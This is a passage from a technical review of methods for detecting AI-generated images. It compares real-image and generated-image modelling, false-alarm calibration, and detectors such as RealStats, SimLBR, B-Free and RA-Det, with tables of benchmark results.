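Counting both directions matters because the sign of the difference isn't reliable. RIGID, an earlier detector, assumes that noise disturbs generated images more than photographs, much as ConV does with its transformations. For some generators, the opposite is true:

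| Generator | RIGID, AUROC | RealStats, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| Wukong | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| SDXL | 85.3% | 64.4% |
| StyleGAN2 | 76.2% | 57.6% |
| Average over 22 test sets | 76.9% | 77.3% |

RealStats and RIGID have nearly equal averages, and neither is high. RealStats avoids RIGID's reversed rankings but does worse where RIGID's assumption was right. The two-sided test probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because RealStats also combines several encoders.

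Before combining p-values, Zisman and Shaham look for a group of K statistics that are close to independent on real images. They offer two ways to combine them. The first uses only the smallest p-value:

P = 1 − (1 − p_min)ᴷ

The second, Stouffer's method, converts each p-value to a position on the normal curve and adds the positions up:

P = Φ( (1/√K) Σᵢ Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With K = 4, the two methods can disagree sharply:

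| Four p-values | Smallest p-value | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.18 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

The first method suits a generator that only one encoder notices. The second suits a generator that slightly disturbs all of them.

RealStats is easy to extend, but choosing which statistics to add for a new generator requires images from that generator. Zisman and Shaham added a statistic from another detector that did well on three of the generators where RealStats was weaker. The average AUROC rose from 77.3% to 79.2%, but the AUROC on Midjourney fell from 66.1% to 51.8%.

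### What the false-alarm guarantee assumes

The combined p-value of a real image should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Flagging every image with P below 0.01 would then flag 1% of real images, whatever generators exist. This follows only under three conditions:

- The reference images are independent random draws from the population of real images.
- Real test images come from that same population.
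- The combined statistics are independent of one another.

Even then, the result is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large reference set. A new image that is more extreme than every reference image gets a p-value of zero. With N reference images, this happens to a fraction 2/(N + 1) of real images for each statistic. With 1,000 reference images and four statistics, about 0.8% of real images get a combined p-value of zero under the first method. A threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate would then produce about eight times as many false alarms as intended.

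The statistics are also only approximately independent. Zisman and Shaham accept weakly related pairs, then check on a sample of real images that the combined p-values look evenly spread. A check of overall spread can miss a small excess of the very low p-values that cause false alarms.

The second condition is the most demanding. Zisman and Shaham tested what happens without it by using 1,000 faces from one collection as the reference and 30,000 faces from another as the real test images. The p-values of the real faces were no longer evenly spread. AUROC was still 79%, which they take as a sign that the scores remain useful. The scores are useful for ranking images, but a 1% threshold no longer guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate, and that guarantee was the main reason to prefer p-values.

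The guarantee also holds only on average over all real images. Suppose 5% of real uploads are scans of old prints. A detector that flags 15% of the scans and 0.26% of other real images has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, but people who upload scans are far more likely than others to have their images wrongly flagged.

### A million images

Suppose all the conditions hold and a platform checks a million images, of which 1% are generated. Its detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of generated images.

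| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 generated images | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 990,000 real images | 9,900 | 980,100 |

The detector flags 9,900 real images along with the 9,000 generated ones, so a flagged image is more likely to be real than generated. A p-value below 0.01 means that less than 1% of real images would look so unusual, not that the image has less than a 1% chance of being real. For nine in ten flagged images to be generated, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, which the example with 1,000 reference images couldn't achieve.

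A detection rate of 90% is also optimistic. If the scores of real and generated images followed normal distributions with equal spread, catching 90% of generated images at a 1% false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 99.5%. Under the same assumption, ConV's AUROC of 87.1% corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%, and RealStats's 77.3% to about 10%. RealStats would then catch roughly 1,000 of the generated images and still wrongly flag 9,900 real ones.

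The same arithmetic applies to generated-ID detectors, but their thresholds control a different error. FLIPAD's threshold, for example, limits misses for the known generator but leaves the false-alarm rate on photographs unknown. Real photographs are enough to set a real-ID detector's false-alarm rate, but not to predict how many generated images it will miss. For a platform that worries most about false accusations, this control over false alarms is a strong argument for modelling real images, as long as the reference photographs resemble the ones people upload.

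## Whether a sample of real images can stand for all of them

A false-alarm rate set on reference photographs holds only for images that resemble them. The generated-ID framing rests on the assumption that real images are too diverse for any collection to represent. Researchers who model real images tend to assume instead that photographs change slowly while generators change fast. In *SimLBR*, Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026) describe the shifts caused by better camera sensors as minor and often irrelevant for long periods.

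The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of diversity. Real images differ in their subjects, in how a camera recorded and processed them, and in later compression and resizing. A detector that looks for low-level traces doesn't respond equally to all three.

### Which differences matter

Content is the most obvious difference, but it seems to matter least. When Gushchin and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of 16 detectors, the average varied by about 0.05 between kinds of content and by about 0.31 between generators. Content still had some effect on false alarms. At the usual threshold, the detectors flagged fewer real photographs when the photographs contained more faces.

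The scale of a camera's pixels can matter much more. Pandey trained a detector on photographs and their autoencoder copies, then tested it on Synthbuster, where each generated image has a matching photograph from RAISE, a collection of camera images more than 4,000 pixels wide. The detector caught 84.5% of the fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate when Pandey shrank the photographs to the size of the generated images, but only 68.2% when Pandey cropped a piece of that size from the centre of each photograph instead. The cameras were the same, and Pandey reset the threshold each time, but shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, while cropping leaves them as the camera's software produced them.

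Later compression can also change a detector's error rates. When Pandey re-saved familiar photographs as JPEGs at quality 75 without changing the threshold, false alarms rose from the intended 5% to between 15% and 19%. Gushchin and colleagues found that neural compression, which uses a trained network to store an image, mainly made conventional detectors flag more real images, whereas repeated JPEG compression especially increased the number of generated images they missed.

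A collection can therefore include every imaginable subject and still be a poor sample, if all its photographs went through the same few steps.

### A closed boundary around real photographs

Dhakal and colleagues tested the strict form of the real-ID framing by training a one-class SVM, the method Bi and colleagues had used, on DINOv3 features of real images. They tried several values for the setting that controls how many training images may fall outside the boundary, and kept the best one.

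The SimLBR paper plots the SVM's results without giving the numbers, but describes the SVM as substantially worse than SimLBR on both GenImage and AIGC, a benchmark with 16 generators. SimLBR's average accuracy was 94.5% on GenImage and 88.4% on AIGC. The paper's explanation is that modern generated images often have features close to those of real ones, so many fakes fall inside the region the SVM treats as real.

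Low accuracy could also mean that real test images fell outside the region, rather than that fakes fell inside it. The conference supplement to *SimLBR* (2026) lists the sources of the photographs, which helps to distinguish the two explanations. For AIGC, the training photographs came from LSUN, while the test photographs came from LSUN and four other collections, two of them of faces. Unfamiliar photographs could easily have caused some of the errors there. For GenImage, all the photographs came from ImageNet, so the second explanation is more convincing.

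### Blending fakes into real images

SimLBR keeps the aim of a tight boundary around real images but uses generated images to decide where it should go. Training works like this:

1. DINOv3 converts every training image into a vector of features, and its own weights stay frozen.
2. For each real image, the procedure picks the label "real" or "generated" at random.
3. If the label is "real", the image's features stay as they are. If it is "generated", the procedure mixes in the features of a randomly chosen fake.
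4. A small network learns to predict the labels.

With L_R for the real image's features and L_F for the fake's, the mixture is

L = α L_R + (1 − α) L_F

where α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8. Every mixture is therefore at least half real, and the network never trains on an undiluted fake. If α is too low, the mixtures are easy to recognise and the boundary can stay loose. If it is too close to 1, the network has to give opposite labels to nearly identical vectors.

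In the one-feature example from the start of the report, the training generators have mean 0 and the familiar photographs have mean 4, so an ordinary classifier puts its threshold at 2. The mixtures average 2.6, and the best single threshold between them and the photographs is about 3.3. With that threshold, the detector catches 63% of the images from an unseen generator with mean 3, up from 16%, but it also flags 25% of familiar photographs, up from 2%. It still flags the unfamiliar photographs at −4.

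Blending can only move the threshold when there is one feature, but with many features it can also change which ones the network relies on. But every blend lies between a real image and a fake from the training generator, so blending directly tightens the boundary only in that direction. It provides little information about new generators, or new kinds of photograph, that differ in some other direction.

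Dhakal and colleagues trained the same network with and without blending. The satellite images in the last row come from ten generators, two of which they used in training.

| Training generator, test set | Fakes caught: without | With blending | Real images flagged: without | With blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, AIGC | 54.1% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| ProGAN, Chameleon | 7.2% | 75.8% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
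| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenImage | 85.8% | 93.9% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Chameleon | 89.0% | 93.0% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| DiffusionSat, satellite images | 48.3% | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In every row, blending caught more fakes but also flagged more real images as fake. In the fourth row, overall accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.6%. The gains depended on DINOv3. With DINOv2 features, average accuracy over the first four settings fell from 68.9% to 68.5%.

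The GenImage and Chameleon rows for Stable Diffusion come from the same detector, so they also show how well one sample of photographs represents another. The detector learned from ImageNet what real images look like. It flagged 5.0% of other ImageNet photographs but 19.9% of the Chameleon photographs, which came from the web.

### Measuring the worst case

Dhakal and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides the risk of failing on the next generator. They therefore report the lowest accuracy on any tested generator, along with a reliability score adapted from the Sharpe ratio in finance:

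reliability = (mean accuracy − 50) / standard deviation of accuracy across generators

A detector scores well if it beats guessing by a wide margin and does so consistently.

| Detector | GenImage: mean | Lowest | Reliability | AIGC: mean | Lowest | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLBR | 94.5% | 88.0% | 11.9 | 88.4% | 75.5% | 6.2 |
| AIDE | 86.9% | 66.9% | 3.0 | 92.8% | 73.3% | 5.4 |
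| PatchCraft | 82.3% | 72.4% | 4.3 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 4.4 |

SimLBR is the steadiest of the three on both benchmarks, although its average on AIGC is the lowest. Dhakal and colleagues point out that the lowest measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true worst case, because a future generator may be harder to detect than any in the test.

Both measures account for the generator a detector handles worst, but not for the kind of real image it handles worst. A detector could get an excellent reliability score while flagging most scanned prints as AI-generated, if the benchmark contained few scans. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that SimLBR assumes a fairly stable distribution of real images and leave tests of that assumption to future work.

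SimLBR looked weaker in Pandey's retest, which saved all images in the same format and set each threshold to flag 5% of real images from the benchmark itself. SimLBR caught 85.3% of GenImage's fakes, but only 45.0% of those from the hardest generator. On Synthbuster, it caught 80.3% of fakes overall and 41.9% of those from the hardest generator.

The same retest shows that blending improves detection as well as moving the threshold. Pandey trained one network with blending and one without, each on 10,000 real images and 10,000 fakes. At equal false-alarm rates, blending raised the share of fakes caught from 80.3% to 83.8% on GenImage, from 73.2% to 81.1% on Chameleon and from 78.4% to 81.3% on Synthbuster. These gains are useful but much smaller than the jump from 7.2% to 75.8% in the ablation. Pandey trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the detector was already fairly good without blending.

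SimLBR also handles processed photographs well. With its threshold unchanged, it flagged only 3.7–5.7% of photographs that Pandey had resized or recompressed. Such processing therefore probably doesn't explain why it flagged a fifth of Chameleon's photographs, and something else about them must have been unfamiliar.

### Removing what differs between sources

Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) write in *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening* that it would be ideal to model real images and measure how far a new image deviates, but that the diversity of real images makes this impossible. They support the claim with a citation rather than a measurement, and the cited work is itself about detecting computer-generated images using only real ones.

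Their alternative is to remove patterns that vary from one source to another. Like Bi and colleagues, they subtract a denoised version of the image, which leaves a noise residual. Neighbouring values in that residual are correlated in ways that differ between generators, and a classifier can memorise those correlations. Whitening removes them. If X holds overlapping patches of the residual, one patch per row, and Σ is their covariance matrix, the whitened patches are

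S = X Σ^(−1/2)

Pilavcı and colleagues keep only the central pixel of each whitened patch, which is equivalent to running one 32×32 filter over the whole residual. They compute a new filter for each image.

For example, if two neighbouring noise values, a and b, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, whitening replaces a with 1.19a − 0.40b and b with 1.19b − 0.40a. Each value loses the part that its neighbour predicts, and the two new values are uncorrelated.

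To test this, Pilavcı and colleagues trained a network on 600 RAISE photographs and 600 images from one of Synthbuster's nine generators, then tested it on the other eight. They did this 20 times for every generator. Using residuals instead of the original pixels raised average accuracy on unseen generators by 3.7 points, and whitening the residuals brought the gain to 12.6 points. The gain was 31.8 points for the network trained on DALL·E 2. Whitening worked poorly for Firefly and GLIDE, whose images kept distinctive patterns.

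This is good evidence that whitening helps with new generators, but it can't support the claim about real images. Every photograph in the main experiment came from RAISE, so the networks were never tested on an unfamiliar kind of real image.

### Extending a biased sample

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Real Distribution Bias Correction*, take the opposite view. They study manipulated faces, but they argue that real photographs in general should follow one stable distribution, because cameras record a physical world with fixed laws of light and reflection. In their view, any dataset is a distorted sample of that distribution. They try to correct for the shift that particular cameras introduce and for the sample being too small because it covers a narrow range of people.

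Their starting point is the central limit theorem. If R̄ is the average of N independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then for large N

√N (R̄ − μ) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

whatever the shape of the original distribution. Liu and colleagues repeatedly draw batches of real training images, 32 at a time by default, and record the mean and covariance of each batch's features. They fit normal distributions to these records. During training, they draw a mean μ′ and a covariance S′ from the fitted distributions and use them to whiten the features x of every image, real or fake:

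z = (x − μ′) / √S′

The noise in real images is expected to be nearly Gaussian. Mean and covariance fully describe a Gaussian, so whitening should leave nothing distinctive in a real image, while skewed or heavy-tailed patterns in a fake should stand out. Drawing new values of μ′ and S′ is meant to show the network how real images from other sources might look.

The theorem doesn't justify that last step, because it describes how batches from one source vary, not how far another source may lie from it. If a feature has standard deviation 1, the means of batches of 32 have a standard deviation of 0.18. A collection from other cameras with its mean shifted by 1 would be more than five of those smaller standard deviations away, so the procedure would almost never imitate it. Liu and colleagues accept that biased data can't recover the true distribution, and describe the fitted distribution as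 a way to extend what the training set shows.

The random draws help. On Celeb-DF, a set of face-swapped videos, the AUROC was 64.6% for the plain network, 84.1% with a fixed whitening matrix and 96.0% with random ones. The average over four unfamiliar datasets was 91.8%, compared with 89.1% for the best earlier detector. The improvement may simply be because adding random variation to the features makes the network less dependent on their exact values.

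Liu and colleagues also report accuracy on real faces alone, which tests their central claim more directly. This table converts it to false alarms:

| Test set | AUROC, full method | Real faces flagged: plain network | Real faces flagged: full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (familiar) | 99.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| UADFV | 99.2% | 38.8% | 8.2% |
| DFDC preview | 89.3% | 39.8% | 19.1% |
| DFDC | 82.7% | 47.3% | 37.2% |
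| Celeb-DF | 96.0% | 68.6% | 60.4% |

The method lowers false alarms on every dataset, and on UADFV it performs as well as it does on familiar faces. But it flags three in five real faces from Celeb-DF as fake. The high AUROC there means it still ranks most fakes above most real faces, so the scores of both must have shifted towards "fake". A threshold chosen on real Celeb-DF faces would correct this, but choosing it requires already having a sample of them. This correction wouldn't be necessary if the training set had given access to one stable distribution of real images.

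*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (Niu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence that real images form a compact class. Its t-SNE plot of CLIP features for GenImage shows the real images in a cluster, with most generated images outside it. This seems to contradict Dhakal and colleagues' explanation for the failure of the one-class SVM, although the two papers use different encoders. A t-SNE plot is also weak evidence of compactness, and all the real images in this one come from ImageNet, so it may show only that ImageNet is compact, rather than photographs in general.

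### What collections teach by accident

Photographs in a collection usually share a history, such as the hidden WEBP compression in LSUN, and a detector can mistake that history for a sign that an image is real. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, tested RINE on DALL·E 3 images made to match photographs from either RAISE or COCO. Although the generator was the same, the scores could cross the threshold depending on which collection the images were based on.

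Benchmarks have the same problem. Pandey found that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A rule that checks only the width would catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms. When Pandey gave the fakes the same sizes and compression as the real images, the share that SimLBR caught fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. Most of that drop came from the extra processing, and about 2.4 points came from removing the size difference.

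How the photographs are prepared can change which detector scores higher. On Synthbuster, Pandey's detector scored about four points higher than SimLBR when the photographs were shrunk and about ten points lower when they were cropped. SimLBR's score changed by only 2.4 points.

Guillaro and colleagues' remedy, B-Free, generates the fakes from the real images. They started with 51,517 COCO photographs and used Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting mode to make three types of fake from each. For the first type, they gave the model an empty mask, and it regenerated the whole picture with the same content. For the other two, the model replaced an object with another of the same category or of a different one. They also added a copy of each type with the original background restored, which gives six fakes per photograph. Subject, composition and size match across the real and fake classes, so a detector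 can't use them to tell the classes apart.

They trained a DINOv2 network on several versions of this data and tested it on ten sets of images, including recent generators and pictures from social media. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated images.

| Fakes used in training | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from text descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
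| Photographs passed through an autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Photographs regenerated by diffusion | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Regenerated, plus objects replaced within the same category | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| All six kinds, plus noise, scaling and similar changes | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Across the first three rows, AUROC hardly changes while accuracy rises by almost 20 points. Closer matching therefore barely improved the ranking at first and mostly moved scores to the correct side of the threshold. The data also helped other detectors. For example, RINE's accuracy rose from 65.0% with its usual ProGAN training set to 83.2% with B-Free's.

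These results put a rough upper limit on how often B-Free mistakes unfamiliar photographs for fakes. Its balanced accuracy was 99.8% on SDXL images and RAISE photographs, so even if it caught every fake, it flagged at most about 0.5% of the photographs, although it had trained only on COCO. The limit is about 9% for Facebook images and 28% for Reddit images, but the true rates may be much lower because some of the errors were probably missed fakes. One collection can evidently stand for a very different one when the fakes are closely matched to the first. The network only needs to learn a difference between the classes that stays the same from one collection to the next, not everything that photographs have in common.

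B-Free still depends on one generator. Guillaro and colleagues expect it to fail on a future generator that works in a completely different way.

REALIS, the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, controls for many of the same biases without editing photographs. It bases each prompt on a real image, applies the same limits on measured image characteristics to real and generated images, and keeps each photograph in the same data split as all the fakes derived from it. Training includes only classic processing such as JPEG compression, blur and noise, while watermarks and neural compression appear only in the tests.

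Gushchin and colleagues began with 13 million real images and removed about 78% of them, including collages, watermarked pictures, cluttered scenes and images dominated by text. This filtering keeps detectors from relying on shortcuts, but it also removes many of the unusual real images that people upload. A detector's false-alarm rate on the remaining images is therefore weak evidence of its rate on the discarded ones.

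### Leaving out whole kinds of real image

The most direct way to settle the question is to measure false alarms on kinds of real image that were not in the training set. Existing results cover only a few such kinds and come from different detectors, thresholds and training sets. Sundara Rajan and Lee's test on paintings and game frames comes close to this, but it lacks a baseline.

A better experiment would collect perhaps twenty kinds of real image, such as film scans, screenshots, phone photographs, paintings and pictures saved from messaging apps. Researchers would train a detector on all but one kind, set its threshold to flag 5% of new images from the familiar kinds, and count how many images of the missing kind it flags. They would repeat this for each kind. With 1,000 images per kind, the measured rate would usually fall within about 1.4 percentage points of a true rate of 5%. They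 would also need to report the share of fakes caught at the same threshold, because a detector that labels almost everything real would otherwise look nearly perfect.

The groups should also separate the sources of diversity. One round could hold out subjects while keeping the cameras and processing the same, another could hold out cameras, and a third could hold out types of compression. Two-class, real-ID and generated-ID detectors should all use the same encoder and training images.

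The number of kinds of real image in training should also vary. If false alarms on the kind left out fall towards 5% as training includes more kinds, a broad enough collection can stand for the rest, and p-values calculated against it would be roughly valid. If false alarms level off at 20% or 60%, more photographs of the same kinds won't help. The generated-ID framing would then have an advantage if it kept false alarms low on the kinds left out and still detected images from unseen generators.

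## Whether generated images form one compact class

The generated-ID framing also assumes that a boundary drawn around known generated images will contain most images from new generators. A direct test would train a one-class or energy-based detector on images from many generators and treat real images as out-of-distribution, as Zeng and colleagues did with text. A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to December 2026 found no image study that does this. The review by Xu and colleagues describes out-of-distribution detection with real images as the modelled class.

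He and colleagues come closest to testing whether generated images form one compact class. Their small autoencoder learned the features of images from one generator at a time, and a two-class classifier made the final decision. Average accuracy ranged from 90.8% to 93.9% depending on which of five generators supplied the images, so the choice of generator mattered little. But this doesn't show whether one closed boundary could contain images from all five. Bi and colleagues tried and failed to build a region from generated images, but they don't say which generators they used, so their failure doesn't settle the question either. The rest of the evidence is indirect and concerns how much generators differ and what their images share.

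### How generators spread the class out

He and colleagues propose that real and generated images each form a compact group in CLIP's features. Their plot only partly supports this, because real images mostly gather in one region but each generator's images form a separate cluster.

Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, measured the spread directly. They started from a standard identity:

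variance of all generated images = average variance within each generator + variance of the generators' means

If every generator imitates the same photographs, the variance within a single generator's images should average about the same as the variance of the photographs, and differences between generators add to it. A test of this used 8,000 ImageNet photographs and 8,000 generated images, with the number of generators varied from one to eight. The total variance of the generated images rose with the number of generators and exceeded that of the photographs, which stayed level. In another dataset, with thousands of generators and more varied photographs, the generated images were still more scattered than the photographs.

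The flat line for photographs is less informative than it looks, because all the photographs in the smaller datasets came from ImageNet. The first term can also be smaller than the variance of real images if generators produce less varied images than those they were trained on. Still, the result fits poorly with the generated-ID framing, since it is the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found among machine-generated texts.

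As the number of generators grew, a linear rule separated real from generated images less well, and accuracy fell. Networks with all their weights trained for the task handled the added generators better than a classifier on frozen CLIP features.

Variance depends on the features, though. In the earlier example with generators at −10 and 10, each with standard deviation 1, the pooled variance is 1 + 100 = 101, against 9 for real images. Take absolute values and the generated variance drops to about 1. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, train a network to find features of this kind. One part of it tries to identify which generator made an image, and the feature extractor learns to make that part fail. A further loss pulls the N generated images in a batch together:

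(1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of images i and j. This is the average cosine distance between generated images, so the training makes the class compact by design.

The compactness seems to extend in part to diffusion generators. After training on images from two GANs, the detector averaged about 87% accuracy on seven diffusion generators, from 68.4% on Midjourney to 94.8% on VQDM. However, it is a two-class detector that was also trained on real images, so some of that accuracy may come from what it learned about photographs.

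### Telling 45 generators apart

In *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million images from 45 generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. They left out fine-tuned variants, so every generator has a distinct design. They split the generators into three groups of 15, then trained on two groups and tested on the third, rotating which group was held out.

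In each test, the system gets ten example images from each of several generators it has never seen and must identify which generator made a new image.

| System | 5 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| ComFor | 59.9% | 38.8% |
| OmniDFA | 75.3% | 53.5% |

Wu and colleagues trained their own system, OmniDFA, to pull images from the same generator together and push different generators apart, so clusters in its features are expected. ComFor is stronger evidence because its features also separate generators, even though it was trained only to tell real images from generated ones. Generated images therefore seem to occupy several regions of a detector's feature space.

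This result rules out the simplest case, in which all generators leave the same traces and their samples are interchangeable. It doesn't prove that the regions are far apart. If images from three generators had values around 10, 11 and 12 on some feature and real images were near 0, the generators would be partly distinguishable but would still form one compact group. The clusters also overlap, since at 53.5% accuracy nearly half of the images were attributed to the wrong generator.

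Wu and colleagues had 45 generators and could have run the missing experiment, but their method, OmniDFA, instead pulls *real* images towards a single centre and labels an image generated if it lies too far away. On unseen generators, it caught about 97% of generated images and accepted about 94% of real ones. On Chameleon, after they had removed related generators from training, the figures were 77.5% and 88.0%. A fair comparison would keep the dataset and the network but put the generated images at the centre.

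### Several boundaries instead of one

If the class is a set of clusters, one sphere around all of them is a poor fit. Bi and colleagues note that one-class methods can fail when the feature space has large voids between members of the class, and real images may well occupy those voids. The obvious repair is to give each generator k its own centre cₖ and radius rₖ, and score an image by the nearest sphere:

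s(x) = minₖ ‖φ(x) − cₖ‖² / rₖ²

The detector labels x as generated if s(x) is at most 1. In the example with generators at −10 and 10, this gives two intervals, each extending 2 on either side of a generator, instead of a single interval that contains nearly every real image.

The existing spheres miss nearly all images from a generator that lies outside them. If a third generator had mean 5, only 0.1% of its images would fall inside the existing intervals, and the detector would call the other 99.9% real. To detect them, someone has to obtain samples from that generator and add a sphere. That sphere, from 3 to 7, would contain 15% of real images, because it lies closer to them than the existing spheres do. False alarms also add up across spheres. If each of 45 spheres holds 0.4% of real images and they don't overlap, the detector flags 18% of real images as generated.

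Ten images may be enough to roughly place the centre of a new sphere, since accuracy in Wu and colleagues' tests rose quickly up to ten examples per generator and slowly after that. The radius is harder to estimate. Even with the centre already fixed, a radius equal to the largest distance from it to any of ten sample images would leave out, on average, about one in eleven of the generator's other images.

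A detector does not need a new sphere for every new generator. Livne and colleagues trained a classifier on 17 generators and used its confidence to detect images from ten others. This worked fairly well overall, but it worked least well on fine-tuned variants, which the classifier confidently attributed to related generators it had been trained on. Such errors would not harm a detector that treats generated images as in-distribution, because it does not have to identify the generator. But that detector would be prone to labelling as real the images that the classifier correctly recognised as unfamiliar.

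### A shared direction

Generated images might have something in common without forming a compact class. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 subject classes. For each subject class, they averaged the features of the photographs and of the generated images separately, then examined the vector from the real average to the generated one.

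The steps were longer than those between random halves of the same images, and they tended to point in the same direction regardless of subject. After removing this common direction, Guo and colleagues found that the remainders were more alike for related subjects, such as two kinds of bird.

On this account, a generated bird and a generated lorry can be as far apart as a photographed bird and a photographed lorry. What they share is a displacement from the real images of their own kind. The detector that Guo and colleagues built follows the same idea. It sorts the training images into 16 groups by visual content and places a real prototype rᵢ and a fake prototype fᵢ on either side of each group's centre. An image's score is

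s(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) [ d(z, rᵢ) − d(z, fᵢ) ]

where z is a slightly adjusted version of the image's features, d is the angle between two vectors, and gᵢ(x) is larger for groups that resemble the image. A score of zero or more means "generated".

With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its only training generator, the detector averaged 97.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks and never fell below 95%. The next best detector averaged 73.3%. Two of the benchmarks cover recent generators, so the displacement evidently isn't specific to Stable Diffusion, although Guo and colleagues measured its direction only for that model.

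This is the best evidence that generated images share a property, but it does little to support treating them as the in-distribution class, because the score is a two-class rule that compares each image with both real and fake prototypes. A sphere large enough to hold generated images of every subject would also contain many photographs.

### A shared fragility

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-Det*, propose a different property that generated images share: small changes to the image disturb their features more than those of photographs. ConV and RIGID use much the same idea with fixed or random changes, whereas RA-Det trains a network to choose the change.

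For an image x, the network produces a faint pattern δ with a limited strength. A frozen DINOv3 encoder f then processes both versions, and the detector computes

s = cos( f(x), f(x + δ) )

One term of the training loss is max(0, s_fake − s_real + 0.1), where s_fake and s_real are the average stability of the generated images and photographs in a batch. The term is zero when photographs are more stable than generated images by at least 0.1. If the averages are 0.95 for photographs and 0.90 for generated images, the penalty is 0.05. The final decision is based on how far and in what direction the features moved, the original features, and the fine detail left after filtering.

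Wang and colleagues changed the training generator to see whether the property was general. These are accuracies:

| Test images | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 older test sets, average | 93.5% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CycleGAN | 96.5% | 82.2% | 95.7% |
| ADM | 88.9% | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| Seven recent test sets, average | 80.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% |
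| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.6% | 91.9% | 82.4% |
| FLUX | 57.2% | 85.4% | 62.7% |

They cite the first row as evidence that the cue doesn't depend on the training generator. The other rows weaken that conclusion. Switching the training generator from ProGAN to Stable Diffusion lost 14 points on CycleGAN but gained almost 15 on Midjourney. Both are among the 16 older sets, and changes like these largely cancel out in the average. The switch also gained 28 points on FLUX, which isn't part of that average. Training on both generators didn't combine the advantages.

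The ablations raise a further doubt about how natural the fragility is. Without the features that measure movement, RA-Det's accuracy on the 16 older sets was 85.7%. With those features but random noise in place of the learned pattern, it was 86.1%. Random noise therefore added only 0.4 percentage points, and nearly all of the benefit of measuring movement came from a pattern trained with real and fake labels. A network trained this way may partly create the difference it measures. Zisman and Shaham found that RIGID, which uses random noise, ranks some generators the wrong way round.

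Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the fragility should be universal. Ignoring very small terms, the average movement of generated images exceeds that of real ones by at least

(ε²/n) · ( Δ − B √(M/2) )

Here ε is the size of a random change and n is the number of pixel values. Δ is how much more sensitive the encoder is near the generator's training images than on real images generally, and B is an upper limit on its sensitivity. M is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between slightly noisy copies of the training images and the generator's output. M is small if the generator has memorised its training set.

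The bound is informative only when it is positive. Since Δ can't exceed B, this requires M to be below 2, and if Δ is a tenth of B, M must be below 0.02. A generator that close to the noisy copies would produce hardly anything else. The theorem guarantees nothing for a generator that makes new images, so the case for universal fragility depends on the experiments.

### When the two distributions are equal

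Any shared property can disappear as generators improve. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove what happens at the end of that process. Let p(x) be the density of real images and q(x) that of generated ones, and let π_r and π_f be the shares of real and generated images in the test. For each image, the best a detector can do is choose the class with the larger product of share and density. Its accuracy is then

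∫ max{ π_r p(x), π_f q(x) } dx

If q equals p everywhere, the larger product is always max{π_r, π_f} · p(x). The density p integrates to one, which leaves

accuracy = max{π_r, π_f}

So no detector is more accurate than always guessing the more common class. If real and generated images are equally common, that guess is right 50% of the time. If 1% of images are generated, labeling every image real is 99% accurate but detects none of the generated ones.

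The best possible accuracy falls gradually to 50% as q approaches p. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the same integral equals ½ + ½T, where T is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At T = 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%. The proof doesn't show that generators will reach T = 0, which would require q to match p in every detail a detector could use, including sensor noise and compression.

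Aczel and colleagues tested which kinds of image a generator reproduces most closely. They trained the same type of diffusion model separately on 19 datasets of 32×32-pixel images, and trained six detectors on each dataset. They measured a dataset's complexity as its compressed size divided by its original size.

| Dataset | Complexity | Average of six detectors | Smallest detector, on pixels | Fine-tuned ResNet |
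|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.16 | 81.7% | 80.3% | 96.0% |
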